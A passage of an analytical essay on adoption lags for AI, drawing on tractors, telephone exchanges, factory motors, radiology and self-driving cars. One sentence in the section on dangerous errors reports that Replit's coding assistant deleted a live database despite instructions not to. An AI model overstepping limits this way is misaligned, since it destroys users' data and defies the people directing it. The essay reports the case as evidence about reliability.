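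His caution is reasonable even for someone who expects fast adoption. A company that is 80 per cent sure the revenue will come on time, and orders as if it were certain, accepts a one-in-five chance of bankruptcy. But we can't tell from his caution which lag he fears, because he also considers the geniuses themselves arriving in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027. That capability lag would bankrupt the company just as slow adoption would.

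### Human speed and dangerous errors

Narayanan and Kapoor expect a much longer adoption lag than Amodei does. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor lists the "speed limits" between a new capability and its economic effect: someone has to build products, organisations have to change how they work, and regulators have to be satisfied. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restate the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation more than capabilities will.

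The limit is tightest where errors are dangerous. Rabanser and colleagues note that American aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. As a rule of thumb, being 95 per cent confident that failures occur less than once in *n* independent trials requires about 3*n* trials without a failure. A firm that will tolerate one payment to a fraudster per 100,000 invoices would have to watch an agent process about 300,000 without such a payment. The agent may be good enough from the first day, but nobody could know that until the test was complete. Simulations and trials at many firms at once shorten the wait, to the extent that they resemble the real work.

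Their other main argument, that reliability lags behind accuracy, supports Patel more than it supports slow adoption. Rabanser and colleagues mention that Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to. A firm that declines to use such an agent is responding to a capability lag. Kapoor and colleagues' first tests of whether agents can do open-ended AI research also show a capability lag, since expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

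Narayanan and Kapoor (June 2026) make a stronger claim in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*. They describe knowledge work as a sandwich: people decide what to make, make it, and deliver it, which includes checking the result and answering for it. They argue that AI has shrunk the middle layer, but that better models will not remove the outer two. They cite a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, in which agents increased the lines of code written eightfold but releases by only 30 per cent. In their view, once AI can make a certain decision, every competitor can delegate it too, and people move on to harder decisions.

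The GitHub figures fit this account, but they also fit a simpler one in which checking takes so long because the code is often bad. Narayanan and Kapoor cite another dataset, from open-source developers who chose to share their logs, in which only 44 per cent of the code that agents produced was committed. They also write that today's AI is too unreliable for teams to ship critical software without testing and understanding the code. Telling the two explanations apart would require seeing whether firms kept their reviewers once agents made no more mistakes than people.

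Narayanan and Kapoor think firms should keep people supervising AI, and that society can require this through norms, liability law and regulation. This is partly a recommendation, and people may not follow it if supervision becomes expensive. Narayanan gives a reason to expect they will follow it, in an interview quoted by Kling (2026) in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*. He predicts that AI will do every task that people can specify precisely, but that people will keep the unspecified ones because of "unknown unknowns".

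### Do new hires face the same rules?

If the steps of the hiring argument are true, no AI can yet replace a skilled employee across a whole job. But the second and third steps assume that a more capable AI would spread without delay, so the argument can't establish that it would. The argument also has little bearing on narrower systems. An agent that only processes invoices could match a clerk's accuracy without being able to learn a new job, and adopting it would be more like installing software than hiring someone.

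The comparison with employees also leaves out some of the time hiring takes. A new accountant arrives with a qualification and references, and joins a firm that already has contracts, a payroll and a manager for the post. Even skilled immigrants can't always start immediately, especially in jobs where mistakes can kill. Doctors who move abroad, for example, usually have to requalify before they can treat patients. Patel himself mentions employers who say a new hire wasn't much use for the first few months.

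New hires do face many of the same security rules, such as limited permissions and checks on their early work. An employer is also generally responsible for its employees' mistakes at work, as it would be for its software's. But an employee can be sacked or prosecuted, and a professional can lose a licence, whereas a firm can only stop using an AI or make a claim against its vendor. Copying, which Patel counts as an advantage, also multiplies errors, because a trick that fools one copy of an agent into paying a fraudster may fool a thousand others.

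In some fields the law treats an AI and a new hire differently, however able the AI is. Kapoor and colleagues mention bans on legal advice from AI, under which a newly licensed lawyer may give advice that a more capable AI may not. *Why AI Won't Revolutionize Law (At Least Not Yet)* (Rozenshtein, Curl and colleagues, 2026) discusses other structural bottlenecks that prevent AI from making legal services cheaper. The invoice agent probably faces no such ban, and many of the missing arrangements, such as a standard contract or an auditor's ruling, need to be worked out only once before other firms can copy them. The hiring comparison should therefore become more accurate as firms gain experience with agents.

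### Reliable but too expensive

Narayanan thinks AI must learn to handle unusual cases inside real organisations, which limits how fast it can improve. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an exchange published in April 2025, Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked him to imagine that a small team had built an agent reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding, but too slow and expensive to sell because it triple-checked everything. He replied that such an agent would change his mind ("That would be super convincing") and that he did not expect cost barriers to matter for long. He had seen nothing at the time to suggest that more computing power alone could make agents reliable.

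Suppose an agent has a 10 per cent chance of getting any invoice wrong, independently each time it tries. If it processes each invoice three times and takes the majority answer, the error rate falls to 2.8 per cent, at three times the cost. The firm can then pay for reliability, and the remaining obstacle may be a cost barrier. But if the agent always fails on the same tenth of invoices, such as the handwritten ones, three attempts leave the error rate at 10 per cent, and the obstacle is a capability lag however much the firm spends.

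Cotra doubted that reliability would have to improve slowly, one unusual case at a time. She suspected that agents lacked one or two general abilities, such as noticing their own mistakes and learning from little data, and that reliability might follow quickly once those reached human level. Narayanan agreed this was possible but thought a long process more likely. He also said it would be a "big shift" if, in 2025 or 2026, a general assistant worked well enough without special set-up that he would want to use it.

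The reliable, expensive agent would show that developers can make an agent reliable without years of practice in real firms. It would not settle the argument about institutions, because the food company's lawyers would still have to approve the agent.

### What would separate the positions

Patel proposed a test based on the video editors he employs, who take many months to understand his taste and his audience. He asked when he would have no preference between a human editor and an AI that had each worked with him for six months. Amodei guessed one to three years, with about even odds. Patel would have been wrong about what AI was missing if one passed by reading old edits and asking questions, with no new method of learning, while Amodei would have been wrong if models kept failing even as their context windows grew.

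The adoption lag can be observed only after such a system exists. Patel expects firms to adopt it more easily than they hire people. Amodei expects revenue to take a year or two to reach the trillions, while Narayanan told Cotra that he expects the economy to take decades to transform. The amount large companies spend on AI in the two years after a system passes Patel's test would therefore be strong evidence for or against each view.

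New companies offer another comparison because they can adopt AI with little friction. If capable AI exists and established firms are just slow to adopt it, start-ups built around it should be able to undercut them and take their customers. If the start-ups also have to hire people for the same work, the cause of the delay is more likely to be the AI's ability, its price, or a law that applies to old and new firms.

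## What delayed older technologies: tractors, electric motors and telephone exchanges

People who expect AI to take decades to transform the economy often point out that older technologies spread slowly. Economists measure this with the *10–90 lag*, the number of years a technology takes to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its eventual users. *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (Manuelli and Seshadri, 2014) cites a study of 265 innovations in which the lag was usually 15 to 30 years. The lag was 54 years for steam locomotives, 25 for diesel locomotives, and only 4 to 12 for hybrid corn, a more productive seed.

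Many technologies spread along an S-shaped "logistic" curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again. On this curve, the odds that a potential user has adopted the technology grow by the same percentage every year. When adoption rises from 10 to 90 per cent, the odds rise from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81. If this lag is 30 years, the odds grow by about 16 per cent a year, and if it is 15 years, by about 34 per cent. In the fastest case for hybrid corn, the lag was 4 years and the odds tripled every year.

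The 10–90 lag leaves out the time before a technology reached its first tenth of users. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) measure from invention instead. Using data on 15 technologies in 166 countries, they estimate that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. In an earlier version, Comin and Hobijn (2008) estimated a mean of 47 years and a median of 35.

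Comin and Hobijn infer most adoption dates from the shape of each country's growth. In their model, use of a technology grows quickly just after a country adopts it and then levels off, so the country where growth is slowing more sharply must have adopted it more recently. For merchant steamships, whose invention they date to a 1788 patent, this method gives adoption dates of 1813 for the United States, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. In the 2008 version, they discarded nearly a third of the estimates because these implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before it was invented.

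Their "adoption lag" also includes any years when the technology did not yet work well enough, which are really a capability lag. The number of these years depends on what counts as the invention. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extends the estimates to 31 technologies and finds an average lag of 41 years. The table shows some of the starting points it uses.

| Technology | The clock starts with | Measure of use | Average lag |
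|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | A silicon cell at Bell Labs, 1954 | Electricity generated | 56 years |
| Electric cars | A General Motors prototype, 1973 | Cars in use | 37 years |
| Wind power | The first reliable multi-megawatt turbine, 1978 | Electricity generated | 23 years |
| 4G mobile networks | Commercial launch in Norway, 2009 | People within range of a network | 2 years |

Nobody could buy the General Motors prototype, whereas 4G was already on sale at the start of the period measured. The 4G figure also includes people who live within range of a network but don't use it. Much of the difference between 37 years and 2 may therefore come from how the starting point and adoption were defined.

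The same problem affects the claim that technologies now spread faster. Comin and Hobijn found in 2008 that the lag between a technology's invention and its adoption by countries was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later it was invented. The trend held before and after 1950, so some of it is probably real. But data that end in 2023 cannot include a 40-year lag for a technology invented in 2009, and recent inventions that spread slowly may not be in the data yet.

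### Were farmers too slow to buy tractors?

American farms had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. Tractors replaced most of them, and cars replaced some of the rest. Tractor numbers grew slowly until about 1940, even though a mid-sized tractor cost about the same in the 1920s as in the 1940s and 1950s, adjusted for inflation.

Several economists concluded that farmers had been too slow to buy tractors. They worked out the farm size above which a tractor would be cheaper than horses, then counted how many farms above that size had one. Sally Clarke put the threshold for the Corn Belt, the corn-growing states of the Midwest, at 100 acres in 1929, and found that only about half of the larger farms had a tractor. She blamed a shortage of credit. Gross (2017) doubts this explanation in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*. About 80 per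 cent of Midwestern farms had a car by then, and many of the farmers who supposedly could not borrow for a tractor had paid for the car in cash. Counting owners also understates use, because some farmers shared a tractor or hired a neighbour who had one.

Manuelli and Seshadri asked whether the slow spread of tractors needed a special explanation. In their model, farmers rent tractors, horses, land and labour by the year and always choose the most profitable mix. They don't need loans or time to learn, and they don't have to own a whole tractor. The economists used actual wages, interest rates, prices and operating costs, such as feed and fuel, for 1910 to 1960 to calculate how many tractors and horses these farmers would have used each year.

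Better tractors and changing farm wages altered the farmers' calculation. The economists' index of tractor quality more than doubled between 1920 and 1955, while the average price rose only modestly. Wages mattered because working with horses took more labour than using a tractor. After inflation, wages stagnated from 1910 to about 1930, fell by half by 1934, and doubled between 1940 and 1950.

Suppose ploughing a field with horses takes 10 hours of labour and $6 of other costs, while using a tractor takes 4 hours and $12. At a wage of $1 an hour, both methods cost $16. If the wage halves, horses cost $11 and the tractor $14. If it doubles to $2, horses cost $26 and the tractor $20. A tractor that was a poor choice in 1934 can therefore be a good one in 1950 because wages have risen, even if neither the machine nor the farmer's attitude to it has changed.

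The model closely reproduces the S-shaped spread of tractors. It follows farm employment and land prices fairly well, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.67 between the model and the historical record. It is less accurate for horses after 1940, predicting a faster decline than actually occurred.

Manuelli and Seshadri then held one input at a time at its 1910 level. With wages fixed, the model gave about 30 per cent too few tractors in the late 1950s. With tractor quality fixed, it gave far too few in every decade. Fixing the price of horses made hardly any difference, because buying the animals was a small part of the cost of working with them. If the model is right, tractors spread slowly mostly because of cost, and farmers who waited chose sensibly.

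But the close fit is weaker evidence than it seems. The economists chose some of the model's parameters to match the numbers of tractors and horses in 1910 and 1960, and estimated others from the years in between. They also averaged prices over five years, which they acknowledge partly makes up for the model's lack of adjustment costs. They show that the curve can be explained without frictions such as scarce credit or slow learning, but farmers may still have faced them.

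### Tractors that could not work in corn

The model also represents a tractor's quality as a single number that rises over time. Gross argues that quality varied at least as much from one crop to another. Ford's Fordson, which appeared in 1917 and made up three quarters of American tractor sales by the early 1920s, worked well in wheat but was too low to pass over rows of growing corn.

According to a 1922 study that Gross cites, such tractors could do 77 per cent of the field operations for common grains but only 38 per cent of those for crops grown in rows. The remaining work on a corn farm took four to six horses, and five or six could run the whole farm without a tractor. A corn farmer who bought a tractor would still have needed nearly all the horses. Gross concludes that early tractors could not have replaced horses on these farms "at any price".

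International Harvester, a rival manufacturer, had begun to develop a tractor for all crops by 1919. In 1921 its executives voted to stop funding the project, which survived only because the president had set aside special funds. The result, the Farmall of 1925, sat higher and had wheels that farmers could set to the width of their rows. The older type made up 96 per cent of the tractors that the four main manufacturers built from 1917 to 1928, but general-purpose models made up over 85 per cent from 1933 to 1940.

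If the design of the tractor was the obstacle, wheat counties should have bought tractors first, and corn counties should have caught up once general-purpose models were available. Gross finds this pattern in census data for about a thousand Midwestern counties. Between 1925 and 1930, each extra percentage point of farmland under wheat went with an extra 0.4 points in the share of farms with a tractor, while the amount of corn made no difference. In the 1930s the roles of the two crops reversed. The result holds after he allows for farm size, credit, labour costs, distance from dealers and New Deal relief.

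Part of what looked like an adoption lag was therefore a capability lag. The farms that Clarke thought should have had tractors in 1929 were in the Corn Belt, where a suitable machine had been on sale for only four years. Gross estimates that if tractors had spread as fast in corn regions as in wheat regions, adoption across the Midwest would have been about a quarter higher in 1930.

Difficulty with integration may explain why tractors spread slowly in the South, where fewer than 5 per cent of farms in the sharecropping states had one in 1940. Manuelli and Seshadri cite Warren Whatley's finding that the way plantations organised their tenants' work discouraged owners from using tractors. The national adoption curve combines these farms with the corn farms that had no suitable machine and others where horses were still cheaper.

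### Ninety years to replace the telephone operator

AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, took even longer to automate the connecting of calls. At first, callers told an operator whom they wanted to speak to, and the operator connected them by plugging a wire into a switchboard. In 1889, Almon Strowger invented a mechanical switch that could do this. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) dates AT&T's first dial telephones to 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia. The company converted its last exchange to dial in 1978, on California's Santa Catalina Island.

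AT&T had few of the usual reasons for delay. It was large enough to spread the cost of development and could easily raise capital. Its engineers had been studying automatic switches since the early 1900s, so it did not lack information. It also made its own equipment, so it did not have to wait for a supplier.

A lack of competition is harder to rule out as a cause of delay. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that regulators limited AT&T's return on capital, which rewarded investment in equipment because the company could use that investment to justify higher charges. They add that Britain and Australia, under different rules, both began automating their exchanges in 1912 and finished in 1976 and 1991. But state-owned postal services ran the telephones in both countries, so the comparison does not show how fast competing firms would have moved.

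Some of the delay before 1919 was a capability lag. In AT&T's trials in the early 1900s, automatic switches neither saved much money nor gave better service than operators. They took about another decade to match operators on speed and accuracy. Yet *Goodbye, Operator* (Price, 2019) describes an automatic exchange that opened in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892. Small independent companies installed many more, often in places where they could not staff a switchboard day and night. A switch that could serve a small town could not necessarily serve New York, so when automatic switches became capable enough depended on the exchange, as it had depended on the crop for tractors.

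### A task connected to everything else

Even a switch as good as an operator did not fit into AT&T's business, which had grown up around operators. They timed calls and wrote the tickets from which the company prepared its bills. They also helped callers who had the wrong number or needed the police. To do without them, AT&T had to change several other things:

- **Equipment:** Telephones needed dials, and exchanges needed new wiring and sometimes new buildings.
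- **Numbers:** Callers in large cities had asked for an exchange by name, followed by four digits. AT&T put letters on the dial so that they could dial the start of the name, and it had to issue new directories.
- **Pricing:** Automation replaced wages with the cost of machinery, and AT&T needed regulators' approval to change its prices.
- **People:** Customers had to learn to dial, and exchanges had to hire mechanics and keep temporary operators until the changeover.

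Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show how such connections can block automation. In the model, several of a firm's activities depend on one shared task, as billing and customer service depended on connecting calls. Automating the task saves money, but the firm loses money if the task and those activities use different methods.

Suppose an activity costs 85 cents per call when people do everything. Automating only the shared task saves 10 cents, but the mismatch between machine and paperwork adds 15, so the cost rises to 90. Automating the activity as well saves another 10 cents and removes the mismatch, so the cost falls to 65. The firm would not automate the shared task alone even if the machine were free. Whether it automates everything depends on the price of all the equipment it would need.

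This suggests a way to tell integration lag from a cost barrier. If firms turn down a capable system even when the vendor offers it for free, something other than its price is stopping them. The test is imperfect because firms would still have to pay to change everything else.

Feigenbaum and Gross also looked for these wider changes in census records. They used newspaper reports and company records to date the arrival of dial service in several hundred cities, then compared the smaller cities' telephone workforces before and after it arrived. The number of operators fell by nearly half, while exchanges employed more clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers.

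Automating switching also led to something like an outcome error nationally. AT&T's engineers had expected it to reduce the need for operators by 70 to 80 per cent. Price reports that the number of operators nearly doubled between 1920 and mid-century, from roughly 178,000 to 342,000, because people made so many more calls. It then fell to 40,000 by 1984. In 1964, when the number was already below 250,000, the economist Elizabeth Faulkner Baker thought the decline might be nearly over, because no machine in the foreseeable future would handle every kind of call. The Bell System, AT&T's group of companies, installed its first permanent electronic switching system the next year.

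### Why small exchanges came last

After Norfolk, AT&T needed almost sixty more years to finish automating its exchanges. Integration alone does not explain this delay, because with experience the company developed a procedure that it could repeat from one exchange to the next. Feigenbaum and Gross explain the delay by the size of the exchanges. They assume that the cost of connecting calls by hand grows with the number of possible pairs of callers, which is *Q*(*Q* − 1)/2 for *Q* subscribers, or more than a billion for a city with 45,000. A town with a tenth of a city's subscribers then saves only about a hundredth as much by automating, which may not pay for the equipment.

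The order in which cities automated fits this explanation. By 1940, 98 per cent of the 50 largest cities in the sample had at least some automatic service, compared with 79 per cent of the next 50, 31 per cent of those ranked 101 to 500 and 7 per cent of the rest. More than two fifths of Americans lived in rural areas that year, which left many small exchanges to automate. Catalina had only about 2,000 inhabitants when its exchange was automated. For such places, cost was the main barrier until the equipment improved or the town grew.

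Price seems to reach the opposite conclusion about costs. He argues that early automatic systems suited small networks because each additional customer made them more expensive to run. Both accounts can be right if only later switches worked well in large networks, which would also fit the disappointing trials.

Price's account of wages is harder to reconcile with the census evidence. He names the rise in wages during and after the First World War as probably the main reason the Bell System changed its mind about automation, and wages also come up in AT&T's own records. But Feigenbaum and Gross find that cities where more young women had jobs, which should have made operators harder to hire, did not automate sooner. Wages may have prompted the national decision without determining the order in which exchanges were automated.

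### Electric motors in factories built for steam

Electric power is the usual example of a technology whose benefits came only after its users reorganised their work. The economic historian Paul David compared it with computers in a 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to a History News Network account of the paper. Yet *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* reports, from David's figures, that in 1900 only 3 per cent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in factories.

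A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned its machines through shafts and belts. Owners built factories with several floors to keep the machines close to the engine, and the belts all ran at the same speed. An owner who replaced the engine with one large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts saved some energy and gained little else.

The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces this change between 1880 and 1930 and argues that saving energy mattered less than producing more with the same capital and labour. Owners no longer needed tall, reinforced buildings to hold up the shafts, and could arrange machines in the order of the work. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) links these factories to a marked acceleration in American manufacturing productivity after the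 First World War, about four decades after the first power stations.

This looks like integration lag, since motors worked long before most factories used them well. But cost also mattered. David emphasised that many owners had steam-powered plants in good working order, which were not worth scrapping for a better layout. Electricity also had to get cheaper. An owner who waited until the old building wore out may have made the same kind of calculation as the farmer who kept horses.

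The measure of success also matters. The number of motors rose before productivity did, because the first motors often went into factories that still had the old layout. Likewise, an office that buys an invoice agent may save very little if the agent fills in the same forms for the same three signatures.

### Why an S-curve does not reveal the cause

Different causes can produce the same S-curve. Fink and colleagues divide theories of the curve into those in which potential users differ from one another and those in which they influence one another. In the simplest theory of the second kind, a technology spreads by word of mouth. If *Y* is the share of firms using it, *Y* grows at a rate proportional to *Y*(1 − *Y*), because users have to meet non-users to persuade them. Growth is slow when there are few users and again when few non-users are left, which gives the logistic curve.

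In the other kind of theory, adoption doesn't depend on persuasion. Suppose firms differ in how many errors they will accept from an invoice agent, with most of them near the middle of the range. If the agents' error rate falls steadily and each firm buys on the day the agent meets its limit, a few tolerant firms buy first, then many in quick succession, then the strictest. Adoption again follows an S-curve, even though no firm was slow to act. The same happens if firms differ in what they will pay and the price falls. A forecaster cannot tell from the curve alone whether the delay came from slow-moving firms, unreliable agents or high prices.

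Whether adoption follows an S-curve depends on what one counts. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (2006), find that technologies do not follow the logistic (S-shaped) curve when the data include how intensively people use them. The share of firms that own an invoice agent might therefore follow an S-curve while the share of invoices that agents process does not.

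A historical delay can serve as a base rate for integration lag only if we know what caused it. Suppose a forecaster expects capable invoice agents at the end of 2027 and adds Comin and Hobijn's average adoption lag of 45 years to get 2072. Those 45 years start at invention, so they already include the time older technologies took to become good enough and cheap enough. The forecaster has counted the capability lag twice and treated any delay caused by high prices as integration time.

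The delay is better measured from when a machine could do the work, among users for whom it probably paid. For the tractor in the Corn Belt, the starting date is 1925. In Iowa, 29 per cent of farms had a tractor in 1930 and 55 per cent in 1940, so it took up to 15 years for half of them to get one. This is an upper limit on integration lag, because wages collapsed during the period and made horses cheaper to use. For telephones, the largest cities are the best guide. AT&T recommended automatic switching for them in 1917, and nearly all had some by 1940, though many still had manual exchanges too.

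These cases suggest an integration lag of perhaps one or two decades for a large physical change that affects many other activities. Two cases are too few for a reliable estimate, and both periods include the Depression. The lag can also be much shorter. Feigenbaum and Gross note that hybrid corn required no dramatic change in farming, and that farmers adopted it quickly once it suited their local conditions.

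A forecaster can therefore ask how many other activities a task affects. Software that flags suspicious card payments can often fit into the existing process. But when the American tax authority began processing returns by computer in the 1960s, it had to introduce taxpayer identification numbers, move work from local offices to central ones and review its whole organisation. Invoice processing is probably somewhere in between. It affects purchasing, budgets, payments and the audit, but a firm can try an agent on one supplier's invoices without changing how it handles the rest.

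### What may be different for software

Manuelli and Seshadri assume that nobody can upgrade a tractor after buying it, so a farmer who expected better tractors soon had a reason to wait. A firm that rents an AI agent has less reason to wait, because it can often switch to a better model without buying anything new. Waiting makes more sense if the firm's procedures work with only one vendor's system, the kind of lock-in that *Pilot Early, Commit Late* describes.

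Size may also matter less for AI agents. AT&T had to put expensive machinery into every exchange, however small, whereas a software company can develop an agent once and sell it to firms of every size. Small firms may adopt agents first, since they have fewer old systems to connect. But if each firm has to clean up its own supplier records, large firms can still bear that cost more easily.

Software can also gain new abilities without a new machine. Corn farmers had to wait for International Harvester to design the Farmall and then had to buy one, while an overnight update could enable every customer's invoice agent to read handwriting. Unlike a tractor, AI can also do some of the work needed to fit it into a business, such as writing the code that connects it to the firm's accounts.

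These differences all favour faster adoption, and generative AI has already reached many people quickly. But they mostly concern the cost and delivery of the technology. AT&T's customers also had to learn to dial, and its regulators had to approve new prices. However quickly it can download the software, an accounts department that lets an agent make payments still has to decide who may overrule the agent and who is responsible for a mistake.

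## Two earlier AI predictions: radiologists and driverless cars

Two of the best-known AI predictions that did not come true on time are now old enough to study the way economists have studied tractors. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, predicted that AI would soon outdo radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. Around the same time, car makers and taxi companies were predicting the year when cars would drive themselves.

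### Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists

In November 2016, Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He called it "completely obvious" that within five years, or ten at most, AI would do radiologists' tasks better than they could (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The five years ended in late 2021 and the ten in November 2026.

The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates the prediction, which was only about what AI could do, from the advice, which made sense only if hospitals would also use the AI and would then need fewer radiologists. A forum discussion, *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, restated the remark as a testable claim that by November 2026 deep learning should be able to replace radiologists completely, leaving aside any legal requirement for a trained doctor.

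Hinton has since narrowed the claim. In May 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, which is the "off-on-timing" defence that Tetlock described. He also now expects AI and radiologists to interpret most images together. That is a real correction, but it removes the basis for the advice, because a hospital that needs a radiologist alongside the AI still has to train one.

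Medical students who ignored him did well. Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*, which summarises an article by Deena Mousa, reports that American training programmes offered 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, 4 per cent more than the year before, and that average pay had reached $520,000, up 48 per cent since 2015. Quiroz-Gutierrez gives a higher average for 2025, $571,000. Consumer prices rose by about a third over the decade, so the real increase in the lower figure was nearer a tenth. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota employs 400 radiologists, 55 per cent more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. One famous hospital is a poor sample, but rising pay and more training places across the country also suggest that demand for radiologists has grown.

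### Plenty of tools, each for a small part of the work

Radiologists had plenty of AI software available. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a model released in 2017 that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of qualified radiologists. It was free and ran on a single consumer graphics card. By 2025 the Food and Drug Administration had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology, yet only 48 per cent of radiologists used AI at all. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports that they use it to decide which scans to look at first, sharpen images and help summarise reports.

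Since a free model was available, the price of software was not the main obstacle, at least for detecting pneumonia. But detecting pneumonia is a small part of reading a chest X-ray, which may also show a tumour, a broken rib or a misplaced tube. Mousa also reports that models can lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy at hospitals other than the one that supplied their training images. Much of the early delay was therefore capability lag, although a 2017 benchmark score suggested that the capability had already arrived.

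People in the field disagree about how much of that lag remains. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said that AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" now. Some health-system leaders say regulation is the obstacle. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, an opinion piece, argues in response that AI is not ready to replace them on any meaningful scale.

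American rules would cause a delay even if Katz is right. Federal law requires a qualified doctor to interpret every mammogram, and Medicare, the public insurer for older people, pays a separate fee when a doctor interprets a scan. A hospital that let AI read scans alone could lose that fee and would itself be responsible for any mistakes. These rules cause an integration lag only where the AI is good enough to work alone. Repealing them before it is good enough would put patients at risk without making the prediction come true.

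### What the Swedish trial tested

The best evidence about AI in everyday screening comes from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to one of two procedures. In the usual procedure, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and helped them spot cancers.

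| Result | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The last row shows the trial's main measure, because cancers that appear between screenings include those the radiologists missed. The rates amount to about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other, which is 12 per cent fewer, but with such small numbers the difference could be chance. The researchers could conclude that screening with AI was no worse on this measure. The higher detection rate is less likely to be chance, and it did not come from raising more false alarms. ICT Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) notes that interim results had already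 shown 29 per cent more cancers detected and 44 per cent less screen-reading work.

This is a strong result for AI as an assistant, but it doesn't test Hinton's claim, because a radiologist still read every mammogram. Most of the reduction in work came from dropping the second reader. In the United States, usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram, so the same system would save much less work there.

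The trial also took nearly five years, from the first use of the AI in 2021 to the publication of the full results in January 2026. If the software was good enough at the start, a cautious health service would have spent those years waiting for evidence of this standard. That wait is adoption lag, though to outsiders the technology would still have looked immature.

### When reading scans is a third of the job

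Even if AI had learned to read images perfectly, radiologists would have kept most of their work. According to Mousa's figures, they spend 36 per cent of their time interpreting images and the rest on tasks such as talking to patients, teaching and administration. Some also carry out operations guided by scans.

Suppose AI cut the time radiologists spend on images by 44 per cent, as it did for screening in Sweden. Images take up 36 per cent of radiologists' time, so they would save about 16 per cent of their total time (0.44 × 0.36). If the rest of their work grew in line with the number of scans, hospitals would need as many radiologists as before once they ordered 19 per cent more scans. This is only an illustration, since it combines a Swedish screening programme with American working hours, but it shows that a small rise in demand can cancel out a large saving on one task.

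Hinton's prediction came true early if it is read as a claim about particular findings on particular images. If it is read as a claim about everything radiologists do with images, it ran into a capability lag, and where AI may now be good enough, rules about who may read a scan add to the delay. The advice to stop training radiologists also rested on an outcome error. Better software would have made that advice right only if it had taken over the rest of the job or if demand for scans had stopped growing.

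### Driverless cars by 2021

In August 2016 Ford said that by 2021 it would have a high volume of fully autonomous cars, with no steering wheels or pedals, operating in a commercial ride-hailing service. A month later John Zimmer, the president of Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, because cars it had already sold would need only a software update.

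None of this happened on time. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) lists twenty such predictions by executives. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none of those had come true.

Musk's failed prediction is the easiest to explain. The cars existed and customers had paid for them, so neither manufacturing nor vehicle price can explain the miss. At the end of 2025, Tesla's taxi service in Austin still carried paying customers with an employee in the front seat. Capability was the binding cause, or at least one of the binding causes. The failure of Zimmer's prediction may have had no single binding cause. Even if a capable car had appeared in 2020, somebody would have had to build a huge fleet and get permission to run it within a year.

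The executives had seen cars drive themselves. Brooks first attended a talk showing a self-driving car on a freeway near Munich in 1987, and in 2012 he rode in one of Google's cars onto Highway 101 in California and safely back. But a demonstration is mostly ordinary driving. Suppose a car meets a situation it cannot handle once every 10,000 miles. A 20-mile demonstration has a 0.2 per cent chance of including one. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, as Waymo, Google's sister company, was doing in early 2026, would meet 400 a week.

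Brooks met one outside his house in San Francisco in November 2025. A delivery truck stood on his steep, narrow street with a nine-foot load sticking out behind it, and an empty Waymo tried to squeeze past. He walked towards the car until it backed away, but it tried twice more before turning round, probably with a remote worker's help. He writes that any human driver would have realised that the truck would eventually leave uphill, and would have turned round.

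Such situations can end a business. Cruise, owned by General Motors, was the first company to run a regular driverless service in the centre of a major American city. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit. General Motors suspended the service late that year and closed it in December 2024.

### Remote helpers and the cost of a ride

Waymo pays people to handle much of what its cars cannot. A car can send images to a remote worker, who tells it what to do. Waymo does not publish how often this happens, but Brooks says people believe it is every few miles. Gig workers also earn around $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open, which a taxi driver would do at no extra charge. Part of the capability lag has become a labor cost, as it did with the clerk who checks every invoice.

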